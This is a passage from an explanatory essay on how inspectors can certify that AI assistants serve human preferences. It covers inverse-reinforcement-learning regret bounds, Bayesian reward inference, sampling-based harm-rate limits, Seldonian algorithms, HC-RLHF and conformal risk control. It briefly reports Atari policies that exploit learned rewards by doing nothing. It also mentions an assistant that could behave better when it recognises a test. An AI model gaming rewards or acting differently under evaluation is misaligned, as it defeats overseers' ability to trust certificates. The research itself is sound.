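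The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but far fewer may be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance on a simulated grid after a few demonstrations, though an inspector could not have vouched for that performance in advance. Brown and Niekum tested a tighter bound, from Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, on similar grid tasks. With nine demonstrations, its upper limit on regret averaged 47.53. No two policies in those tasks can differ in value by more than 10, so the guarantee was uninformative.

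### The smallest guarantee the evidence allows

The largest-difference bound covers all linear reward functions of the permitted size, even those under which the person's behaviour would make no sense. Discarding some of these based on the evidence can give a better guarantee. For instance, feature matching shows only that plan C is within 1 point of plan A. Once the inspector knows that p is at least 0.4, she can say that C is at most 0.2 points worse than A.

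In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) turn this idea into a general framework. They object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how bad the consequences might be if it is wrong.

In their framework, feedback is anything that constrains the true reward function, such as "he chose A over B", "her routine is within 3 points of the best possible" or "this dinner is worth 80% of that one". Constraints like the second allow for people who fall short of the best policy, for whom *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also defines a feasible set. The feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all the constraints, so more feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves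 a similar shrinkage for demonstrations from several imperfect people.

An application is whatever the system will use the reward function for. Lazzati and Metelli describe an application by a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose x if r is the true reward function. When the output is a policy, the loss can be regret. When the system is imitating someone, the loss can be the difference in value between its behaviour and theirs. With this second loss, feature matching is a special case of the framework in which the feasible set contains every permitted linear reward function.

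They recommend the minimax choice, which is the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application:

I = min over x of [ max over r in F of L(r, x) ]

No output has a worst-case loss below I, so I is the smallest bound on loss that anyone can guarantee from the evidence under the stated assumptions. In the scheduling example, I is 2 before the user has chosen anything, 0.4 after he picks A over B, and 0 after he picks D over C. An inspector who has seen only the first choice can't certify any of the four plans at a threshold of 0.3, however capable the assistant is.

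This is more useful to an inspector than Skalse and colleagues' test, which treats ambiguity as harmless only if every feasible reward function gives the same answer. The scheduling example fails that test after the first choice, because the best plan is D when p is below 0.5 and C when it is above. The framework shows that the loss from this disagreement can be kept to at most 0.4 points.

If the assistant may choose at random, the worst case improves a little. Picking C five times in six and D otherwise gives an average regret of one third at both ends of the range. But the wrong probabilities can make the worst case worse. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, one action is best under the first of two reward functions and falls short by a small amount Δ under the second. They suggest mixing it equally with a rival that earns nothing under the first function. By their numbers, the equal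 mixture has a worst-case loss of 0.5, compared with only Δ for the first action alone.

### Asking more or assuming more

When I exceeds the threshold, the inspector can collect more feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's rule is to pick the question whose least helpful answer would reduce I the most. After the user chooses A over B, asking him to choose between B and D would be pointless, since anyone with a p of 0.4 or more prefers D. Asking him to choose between C and D is ideal. If he picks D, D has zero regret, and if he picks C, p is at least 0.5 and C has zero regret.

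She can also lower I without any new evidence, by making a stronger assumption about how the feedback arose. The feasible set is smaller if she assumes the user chooses perfectly than if she lets him err by some amount, so the guarantee looks better. Lazzati and Metelli warn that this reduces the measurable error but risks a larger one that can't be measured. They accept this tradeoff as long as the stronger assumption seems realistic enough.

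In the scheduling example, a little leeway in the user's choices is enough to undo the certificate. Suppose he might choose a plan that is up to 0.125 points worse than its rival. His choice of A over B then shows only that p is at least 0.375, and C's worst-case regret is exactly 0.5, the threshold. With any more leeway, C no longer passes. The certificate should therefore state the leeway next to the threshold.

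### An algorithm for comparing two policies

Worst-case regret is easy to calculate for four plans, but no general method is efficient for every application and every kind of feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower problem of estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another.

1. It estimates from recordings how often each policy takes each action in each situation. If the feedback includes demonstrations, it also explores the environment in which the person gave them.
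2. It searches the feasible set for the reward function that makes the difference in value between the two policies as large as possible, M, and for the one that makes it as small as possible, m. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, for which reliable methods exist.
3. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2. The true difference can't be further from the midpoint than (M − m)/2, which is the uninformativeness.

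The difference in score between plans D and C is 2 − 4p. After the user's first choice it lies between −2 and 0.4, so the algorithm would report −0.8 with a possible error of 1.2. After his second choice it would report 0.2 with a possible error of 0.2.

An inspector can use the same M and m to check an estimate from another method. If there are only a few rival policies, she can also find the worst-case regret by comparing each rival with the assistant's policy and taking the largest M. For plan C after the first choice, M is 0.2 against A, 0.2 against B and 0.4 against D, so the worst-case regret is again 0.4.

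With limited data, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the algorithm's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic terms, the number of recordings of each policy that suffices is

SAH⁵ / (ε²ξ²) × log(1/δ)

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. Exploring the environment of a demonstration takes more, with S + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ). More recordings reduce ε but leave the uninformativeness where it is, because only different feedback or stronger assumptions can change the feasible set.

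These requirements grow polynomially, which computer scientists count as efficient, but doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 32. The remaining quantity, ξ, is the margin by which at least one reward function satisfies all the constraints at once. It shrinks as feedback narrows the feasible set. With p as the only unknown in the scheduling example, ξ falls from 3 after the first choice to 2/9 after the second, which makes 1/ξ² about 180 times larger. The theorem can therefore require the most recordings for the feedback that gives the best guarantee.

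Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a three-lane road on which Alice passes balls, squares and triangles. They gave her rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three objects and generated six pieces of feedback consistent with those rewards: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual runs. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The reward functions that fit the feedback (the feasible set) allowed any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function from the set could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

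The actual error was only 0.19, but an inspector who didn't know Alice's rewards couldn't have known that. Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the six pieces of feedback don't show which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used exact values for the policies and the environment, so it didn't test the theorem about limited data.

### Missing features and improbable preferences

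Every guarantee so far assumes that the listed features include everything the person cares about. Suppose the scheduling user also values a weekly lunch with a friend, which A, B and D keep and C cancels. Let the lunch count as one unit of a third feature, and let the three features have non-negative weights that add up to 1. His choice of A over B is consistent with caring only about the lunch, because both plans keep it, and in that case C has a regret of 1. An inspector who left the lunch out would still certify C at 0.4.

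Abbeel and Ng show that if the features omit something and so slightly misstate the reward of each situation, the system's shortfall relative to the person grows only in proportion to the largest such error. With a γ of 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 per step can add at most 0.2 to the difference in value between two policies. Using this result in a certificate requires knowing how large the largest error is, and the person's behaviour may give no evidence of a feature that never varied.

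Adding features is a partial remedy. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every action in every situation can represent any reward function. But each new feature adds an unknown weight, and the number of demonstrations in their theorem grows slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee may also weaken. Once the lunch is on the list of features, A and C both have a worst-case regret of 1, and no single plan passes at 0.5. If the user then picks D over C, D passes with a worst-case regret of one third, up from zero when the inspector ignored lunches.

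Even with the right features, a worst-case bound can depend mostly on preferences that hardly anyone has. Brown and Niekum tested the largest-difference bound by using it to compare three policies in a driving simulator. Their only demonstration showed a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 |
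| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 |

The safe policy has the worst bound of the three. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the largest difference in feature totals comes from the safe policy's tendency to drive in the right lane. The bound must cover a driver who cares about lanes but not crashes. An inspector with a threshold of 2 would approve the policy that ignores other cars and reject the safe one.

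Restricting the bound to the feasible set would help here, because a demonstrator who keeps avoiding other cars probably doesn't want to hit them. But the feasible set can still contain improbable preferences. After the scheduling user has picked A over B, plan D's regret exceeds 0.5 only if his p is more than 0.625. The inspector may have good reason to think that few people care so much more about saving time than about quiet, but worst-case regret gives a rare preference the same weight as a common one.

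## What does a probabilistic guarantee over preferences promise?

An inspector can stop rare preferences from deciding the result by giving each reward function a probability. She then certifies that the assistant's regret is below the threshold with, say, 95% probability, rather than for every function in the feasible set. With the same evidence, the upper bound on regret is usually much lower, but she has to justify the probabilities.

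### From a prior to a posterior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, works out these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the inspector's prior, her probability for the reward function R before she sees any behaviour. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour D if R were the true reward function. The methods below all take the likelihood from the Boltzmann model. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior.

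Suppose the scheduling user's weight on saving time, p, is either 0.3 or 0.8, and the inspector thinks these equally likely. With β = 1, a user with p = 0.3 would pick plan A over plan B about 38% of the time, and a user with p = 0.8 about 88% of the time. After the user picks A, the probability that p is 0.8 rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.38), or 70%. A weight of 0.3 is still possible, because the user may have picked A by mistake.

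With more than a few features, there are too many reward functions to list, so analysts sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program starts with one set of feature weights and proposes a small change. It calculates how well the new weights explain the behaviour, moves to them if they are more probable, and sometimes does so even if they are less probable. Over a long run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, leaving about 500 reward functions.

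### Sorting the regrets

Brown and Niekum turn such a sample into a bound on the regret of any policy:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy's regret under each one.
3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th, where k is Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover, and z sets the confidence that sampling error hasn't made the bound too low (1.645 for 95%). With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest regret. This is 11 places above the 950th to allow for the chance that the sample contains too few of the reward functions under which the policy does badly.

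The bound therefore involves two separate 95% figures: the confidence about sampling and the share of the posterior that the bound covers. The first matters less as the computer draws more functions, because the margin shrinks from 1.1% of the sample to 0.11% with 100,000 draws. The bound still leaves out 5% of the posterior however many functions the computer draws.

In the four-plan example, suppose the user has picked A over B and the inspector's posterior for p is uniform between 0.4 and 1. Plan C has a regret of 2 − 4p when p is below 0.5 and no regret above that. Its regret is 0.28 at p = 0.43, and p has a 5% probability of being lower, so the 95% bound is 0.28, compared with 0.4 in the worst case. C now passes at a threshold of 0.3, where no plan passed the worst-case test. The inspector would probably need more than 1,000 draws to show that C passes, though, because the 961st smallest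 regret out of 1,000 would typically be about 0.30.

This kind of bound, which financiers call value at risk, doesn't depend on how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. If there is a 4% probability that someone in the household is allergic to nuts, a 95% bound on the grocery assistant's regret can be unaffected by the allergy. Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst cases. For plan C, the average regret in the worst 5% is 0.34.

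### Tests on grids and a highway

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain. For each grid, a computer drew a true reward function and demonstrated the best behaviour under it. The 95% bound on regret averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, on a scale where two policies can differ by at most 10. The bound fell below the true regret in about 2% of trials, and a 99% version never did. Syed and Schapire's method would require 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the bound that the new method gave after one.

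Part of the saving comes from using more information about how the environment works and which actions the demonstrator passed up. The rest comes from giving a weaker guarantee than the older bound, which holds whatever the weights are. The trial conditions also favoured the new method. The true reward functions came from the same uniform distribution used as the prior, the demonstrator never made mistakes, and the assumed β was 100, a high value that suits such a demonstrator.

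When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random a fifth of the time, the bound was often too low with β set to 50. The bound was reliable for β values above 1 and up to 10. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so an inspector following their practice could easily have chosen 50.

The experiments also tested deliberately bad policies. With one demonstration, the bounds failed more often as the policy got worse, except for the very cautious 99% version. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held in more than 95% of trials even for a policy that was wrong in over three quarters of the grid. An inspector with little data therefore has the most reason to doubt the bound when the system is bad.

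In the driving simulator, the probabilistic bound corrects the worst-case ranking, which put the safe policy last. From one demonstration of 100 steps, the 95% bounds on regret were 0.85 for the safe policy, 1.09 for the policy that ignores other cars and 2.44 for the one that tries to hit them. An inspector with a threshold of 2 would still approve the policy that ignores other cars. The experiment had no true reward function, so it could test the ranking but not whether the bounds held.

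### Policies that do nothing in Atari games

Computing the best policy for every proposed reward function is feasible in a grid world but not in a video game. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimate that an Atari game would require more than ten hours of training per sampled function. Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids this computation by learning from ranked recordings of play.

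A neural network learns 64 features from 12 recordings of mediocre play, partly by training on tasks such as predicting which action came between two frames. The method then freezes these features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to score how well each set of weights explains the 66 pairwise rankings of the recordings. No step requires solving the game, so a laptop can draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. For any policy, the method computes the predicted return under each function and reports the 5th percentile as a lower bound. This bound on return doesn't show how far the policy falls short of the best one.

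Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether the bound would catch policies that exploit the learned reward. In several Atari games, a player who does nothing can survive for a very long time without scoring. If the learned reward gives a little for every moment of survival, doing nothing looks excellent. In three of the five games they tried, it had a higher average predicted return than the best of four policies trained on the real score:

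| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Seaquest | Best of the four | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
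| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the bound worked as intended. The sampled reward functions gave widely different values to doing nothing, so the 5th percentile of those values was far below that of any policy that actually played. In Breakout, the bound was low for doing nothing but much lower for the policy with by far the highest real score, so an inspector relying on it would have preferred the policy that never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues think the high-scoring policy's bound was probably so low because it hit layers of bricks that no recording had reached.

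Seaquest is the most worrying case for a certificate. At least 95% of the sampled functions assigned a return of 842.5 or more to a policy of doing nothing, about 33 times the bound for the best real player. The bound can reveal a bad policy only if enough of the sampled functions assign it a low return, and here nearly all of them wrongly assigned it a high one.

Adding recordings fixed both failures. One ranked recording of a policy that does nothing lowered that policy's bound in Seaquest from 842.5 to −578.2, and two extra recordings put the Breakout policies in the right order. But Brown and colleagues already suspected that doing nothing would exploit the learned reward, and an inspector who hasn't thought of an exploit won't know to ask for a recording of it.

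Length of play also distorted the rankings when one person deliberately played Space Invaders in different ways. Hiding behind a barrier and scoring nothing gave a bound of 39.0, while shooting only some columns of aliens and scoring 315 gave 25.9. When the recordings were cut to equal length, the second way of playing had the higher bound.

The rankings in the main experiments came from the real game scores, so they contained none of the errors a human judge would make. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampling has converged and the preferences are accurate.

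### Deciding when a robot has seen enough

A robot can also use the bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the demonstrations sufficient once

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

One change is to replace the approximation in the formula for k with the exact binomial distribution, which makes very little difference with 1,000 draws. A more important change is to divide regret by the regret of acting at random, so that 0 means the best possible policy and 1 means no better than chance.

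This change matters in the scheduling example. At p = 0.43, plan C's regret is 0.28, while a random choice among the four plans has an average regret of only 0.18. The 95% bound on C's normalised regret is therefore about 1.58, and C has a 10% probability of serving the user worse than a random plan. A threshold of 0.3 points looked strict only because the four plans are close together when p is low.

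Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the learned policy no longer changes. It often stopped too early, since several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information. The second stops when the policy matches demonstrations held back for testing. It was about as accurate as their rule but needed more demonstrations. In simulations with suboptimal demonstrations, their rule wrongly indicated success less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

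Trinh and colleagues then tried it with 11 people, who taught a robot two simple tasks. Although the participants either received or designed a reward function for each task, 14% of their demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The robot asked for demonstrations in about a quarter of the situations, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. Participants rated its final policies above 4 out of 5 on average, but the difference from the other rules wasn't statistically significant. Trinh and colleagues leave estimating each person's β to future work.

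They also apply the method to improvement over an existing policy. If that policy were the household's own way of shopping, the method would provide a comparison with it, which a bound on regret does not.

Newer work reduces the effort needed to collect the evidence and the computation needed to obtain the posterior. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) choose the starting situations from which a demonstration should reveal most about the policy's regret. They aim for a regret below ε with probability 1 − δ, and reach it by keeping the loss from each decision below ε(1 − γ). They prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations needed, which they describe as the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrators. However, they still take the probability over the posterior and assume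 β is known.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replace the slow sampling with a fitted approximation to the posterior, which can learn from raw images. They point out that an earlier fast approximation gave a posterior much narrower than the true one, because it used a single estimate of how good each action was. A regret bound based on a posterior that is too narrow could easily be too low, and the margin in Brown and Niekum's formula doesn't cover this error.

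### What the 95% leaves out

The sampling confidence covers only how well the N draws represent the computed posterior. Whether that posterior is trustworthy depends on the prior, the features and the likelihood.

A uniform prior can look neutral and still affect the bound, because the bound depends on which quantity the prior is uniform over. In the scheduling example, the inspector could instead ask how many saved hours one quiet hour is worth to the user. After his first choice, the answer lies between 0 and 1.5. If she treats every value in that range as equally likely, plan C's 95% bound rises from 0.28 to 0.35 on the same evidence, and C no longer passes at 0.3. Brown and colleagues chose the prior in Bayesian REX for a practical reason. They wanted a reward that would train policies well, so they excluded reward functions that give the worst recording a negative return.

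Missing features are harder to correct. If the inspector's list omits the user's weekly lunch with a friend, every reward function that values the lunch has zero probability, and more data cannot raise it.

Brown and Niekum delete repeated pairs of situation and action because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that appear very often. This shortcut does little harm when the demonstrator always acts optimally, but otherwise it can change what the likelihood implies. For example, if a household picks fresh fish over frozen 77 times in 100, deleting repeats leaves one pick of each, and the most likely gap between them falls from 12 points to zero.

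### Checking calibration

A posterior is well calibrated if its 95% bounds hold 95% of the time. The sample grocery certificate uses a similar standard, defining confidence by how often the procedure issues false certificates. A Bayesian bound meets that definition if users resemble draws from the prior and choose as the likelihood assumes. For example, plan C's bound of 0.28 is false for every user with p below 0.43. If such users make up 5% of those who pick A over B, the certificates are as reliable as promised. But if the company sells the assistant mainly to night-shift nurses who badly need quiet, half of the certificates could be false.

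Statisticians can check calibration by simulation. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) describes ways to estimate how often an approximate posterior's intervals contain the true value when that value comes from the prior and the data come from the model. Brown and Niekum's first grid trials are close to this kind of test. Such a test can find a bug or a poor approximation, but it can't show that the prior or the model of choice fits real people, because the simulated people are generated from both. A useless posterior can also pass. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) notes that the prior is itself calibrated, so a method that ignored the data would pass, and recommends also checking the posterior's predictions against data.

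For preferences, that means predicting choices the inspector has held back. If the household picks the first basket in about 80% of the cases where the model gives it an 80% chance, the result supports the model of choice. It doesn't validate the bound on regret, because reward functions that predict the same choices can give different regrets, as with the household's unknown score for a missing dinner.

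A direct check would compare the bounds with people's true regret. Researchers in other fields often know the true value they are estimating. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), for instance, counts how often, across 1,000 samples of labelled data, 95% intervals for a measure of fairness contain its known true value. Nobody has labels for what a household wants. Researchers can create labels by assigning people a reward function, as Trinh and colleagues sometimes did, but the results show how people pursue an assigned goal on a screen and may not apply to how they shop for their families.

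Ratings are another substitute for benefit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves that, with enough calibration data and some further conditions, its intervals for a reward model reach their stated coverage. The theorem requires independent calibration examples from the same distribution as the test cases, each with an observed reward. If that reward is a person's rating, the intervals cover ratings, and the inspector still has to show that a high rating means the person is better off.

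## What can be certified by sampling human judgements?

An inspector can certify a limit on the rate of unacceptable outputs without estimating a reward function. She shows people a random sample of the assistant's outputs and asks whether each one is acceptable. She needs no prior, list of features or value for β, because the people who judge the sample apply their own standard to each case. But the certificate covers only a harm rate, and only the harms those people can recognise.

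### When no failures turn up

The simplest bound applies when the judges find nothing wrong. Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of cases, and the inspector draws n cases independently from those it will face in use. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, she can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 cases the upper limit is close to

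p = 3/n

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. The limit depends on the size of the trial, so a small trial gives a high limit even if the drug is harmless.

Certifying with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and certifying that it is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million. If there is one failure in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the inspector needs about 4,700 trials to certify a rate below one in 1,000. She also has to fix the number of trials in advance. If she keeps adding trials until the record looks good enough, she will issue false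 certificates more than 5% of the time.

Mint (2026) reports Stuart Russell comparing AI with nuclear power and saying that European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. That limit is per year, while 3/n limits the failure rate per trial. For a household that places 52 orders a year, meeting the nuclear standard would require a failure rate below one in 520 million per order, and certifying that would take about 1.6 billion orders without a failure. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day would need about 11 quadrillion answers without a failure. No panel of judges can review that many cases, so a certificate at the nuclear standard would have to rest on something other than sampling.

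Developers can estimate the risk of rare failures by extrapolating from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest probability they observe grows predictably with the number of queries, and they use this pattern to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Developers can use such a forecast to anticipate failures that a small test missed, but it isn't a confidence limit, because it is right only if the pattern continues beyond the data.

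### Algorithms that may return no solution

The 3/n rule applies to a finished system. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose making a statistical guarantee part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm has to satisfy

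Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the model the algorithm produces from them, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a bad result. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to pick a candidate model.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence limit on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is zero or below. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

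The split prevents the algorithm from choosing a candidate that looks safe only by luck. Suppose a developer has 20 slightly unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing a test. If he tests them all and keeps any that pass, he has a 64% chance of keeping at least one unsafe model. The same problem arises if he gets "No Solution Found", trains a new candidate and tests it on the same held-out data.

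Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were much too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, even though its reward function penalised such episodes. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

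The insulin constraint compares the new treatment with the person's existing one only on low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not give machines human-like values or prevent bad behaviour that the user never considered.

The probability δ limits how often the algorithm returns a bad model, but not what share of the returned models are bad. If every candidate a company trains is unsafe, up to 5% may pass a test with δ = 0.05, and all of those certificates will be false. The sample grocery certificate has the same weakness.

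### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to chatbots, in a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains a reward model on people's judgements of which of two responses is more helpful, and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. The chatbot then learns to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold τ. During training, the method adds a pessimistic margin to the cost, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test.

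That test uses m prompts the candidate was not trained on. The cost model scores the candidate's responses, and the candidate passes if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 1,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.2, so for τ = 0 the average cost has to be −0.2 or lower. The t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples.

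Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, an open instruction dataset, and took the human comparisons from an existing dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately. To measure the failure rate, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 resampled training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the runs returned a model that was unsafe by the cost model's scores.

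Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with failure rates up to about 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows, and the trials were not fully independent because they used resampled datasets. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. Another experiment consisted of a single trial, with 4,000 examples reserved for the safety test. The method met all five thresholds from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without such a test, missed the two strictest.

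The guarantee applies to the cost model's score, not to harm as people judge it. The cost model is trained on people's judgements, but nobody reads the responses in the safety test. Even the final comparison of response quality uses GPT-4 instead of human evaluators. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

It is also unclear how much harm a cost of zero represents. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula alone, in which only the gap between two scores matters. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well, but it could turn a pass into a failure. HC-RLHF omits the extra training terms that Safe RLHF used to push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. A model can also pass despite giving a very harmful response, because the test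 uses the average cost. If 99 responses cost −5 and one costs 300, the average is about −2, which meets a threshold of 0.

Experts can also disagree with a cost model. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, an expert checked 94 responses that the Safe RLHF cost model had marked as safe and found 8 of them unsafe. The usual 95% upper limit on the true share of unsafe responses is about 15%. This figure doesn't transfer directly to HC-RLHF, which uses a different cost model. Training a chatbot against a cost model could also lead it to produce more of the unsafe responses that the model wrongly marks as safe.

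An inspector could avoid most of these problems by asking people to label the held-out responses. If they judged 4,000 responses and found none harmful, she could certify a rate of flagged harm below 0.075% for similar prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that their own guarantee also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and users may rephrase a request to evade detection.

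### Choosing how cautious to be

Many systems have a setting that makes them more cautious. Suppose the grocery assistant asks the household before placing an order unless its confidence exceeds some level, and an outcome counts as bad if it places an order the household would have rejected. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose such a setting from n judged cases. The inspector picks the least cautious setting for which

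(number of bad cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit she wants to certify. For a limit of 5% and 999 judged cases, at most 49 may be bad, since (49 + 1)/1000 = 0.05. With fewer than 19 cases, even a perfect record is not enough, because 1/(n + 1) is already above 5%.

The proof treats the next order as the thousandth case:

1. Assume that the cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Each of the 1,000 is then equally likely to be the one the inspector hasn't seen.
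2. If at most 50 of the 1,000 would be bad at a given setting, the unseen one is bad with a probability of at most 5%.
3. The inspector doesn't know whether the unseen case would be bad, so she counts it as bad. This is the "+1" in the formula.
4. The setting she picks is therefore at least as cautious as the one she would have picked with all 1,000 results, and more caution never makes a case worse.

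The method does not depend on how the assistant works or how preferences are distributed, so it suits systems that nobody can interpret. However, the 5% is an average over the judged sample and the next case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies. With any one sample, the inspector may end up with a setting whose true rate is above 5%. In one experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, software outlined polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

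For the grocery assistant, 49 bad cases in 999 give a 95% upper limit of about 6.2% on the true rate. To certify with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, at a setting fixed in advance, the inspector could accept only 38 bad cases. The sample certificate includes this kind of confidence statement about the true rate, so meeting the conformal rule alone wouldn't be enough.

The fourth step of the proof can also fail, because asking more often can do harm. While the assistant waits for the household to reply, the shop might sell out of fresh fish, which is a harm if a missing dinner counts as bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when more caution can make results worse, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. They fix this by scoring each case by its worst result at the chosen setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*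 (2026) gives a more general condition, stability, that makes the guarantee possible for other rules too.

Exchangeability is harder to ensure, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate it. If people judged the orders in October, the household's Christmas shopping isn't exchangeable with them. Orders from new customers in another country aren't either, and neither are the orders an assistant places in real use if it recognised the test and behaved better during it. Randomly sampling orders during use helps with the first two problems, but a later change in the shop or the household still breaks the assumption.

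### Certifying some outputs and withholding others

A limit on the overall failure rate is of little use for a system that is often wrong. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead describes a method that selects individual outputs to certify and leaves the rest for people to check. The method guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share of the certified outputs are unacceptable.

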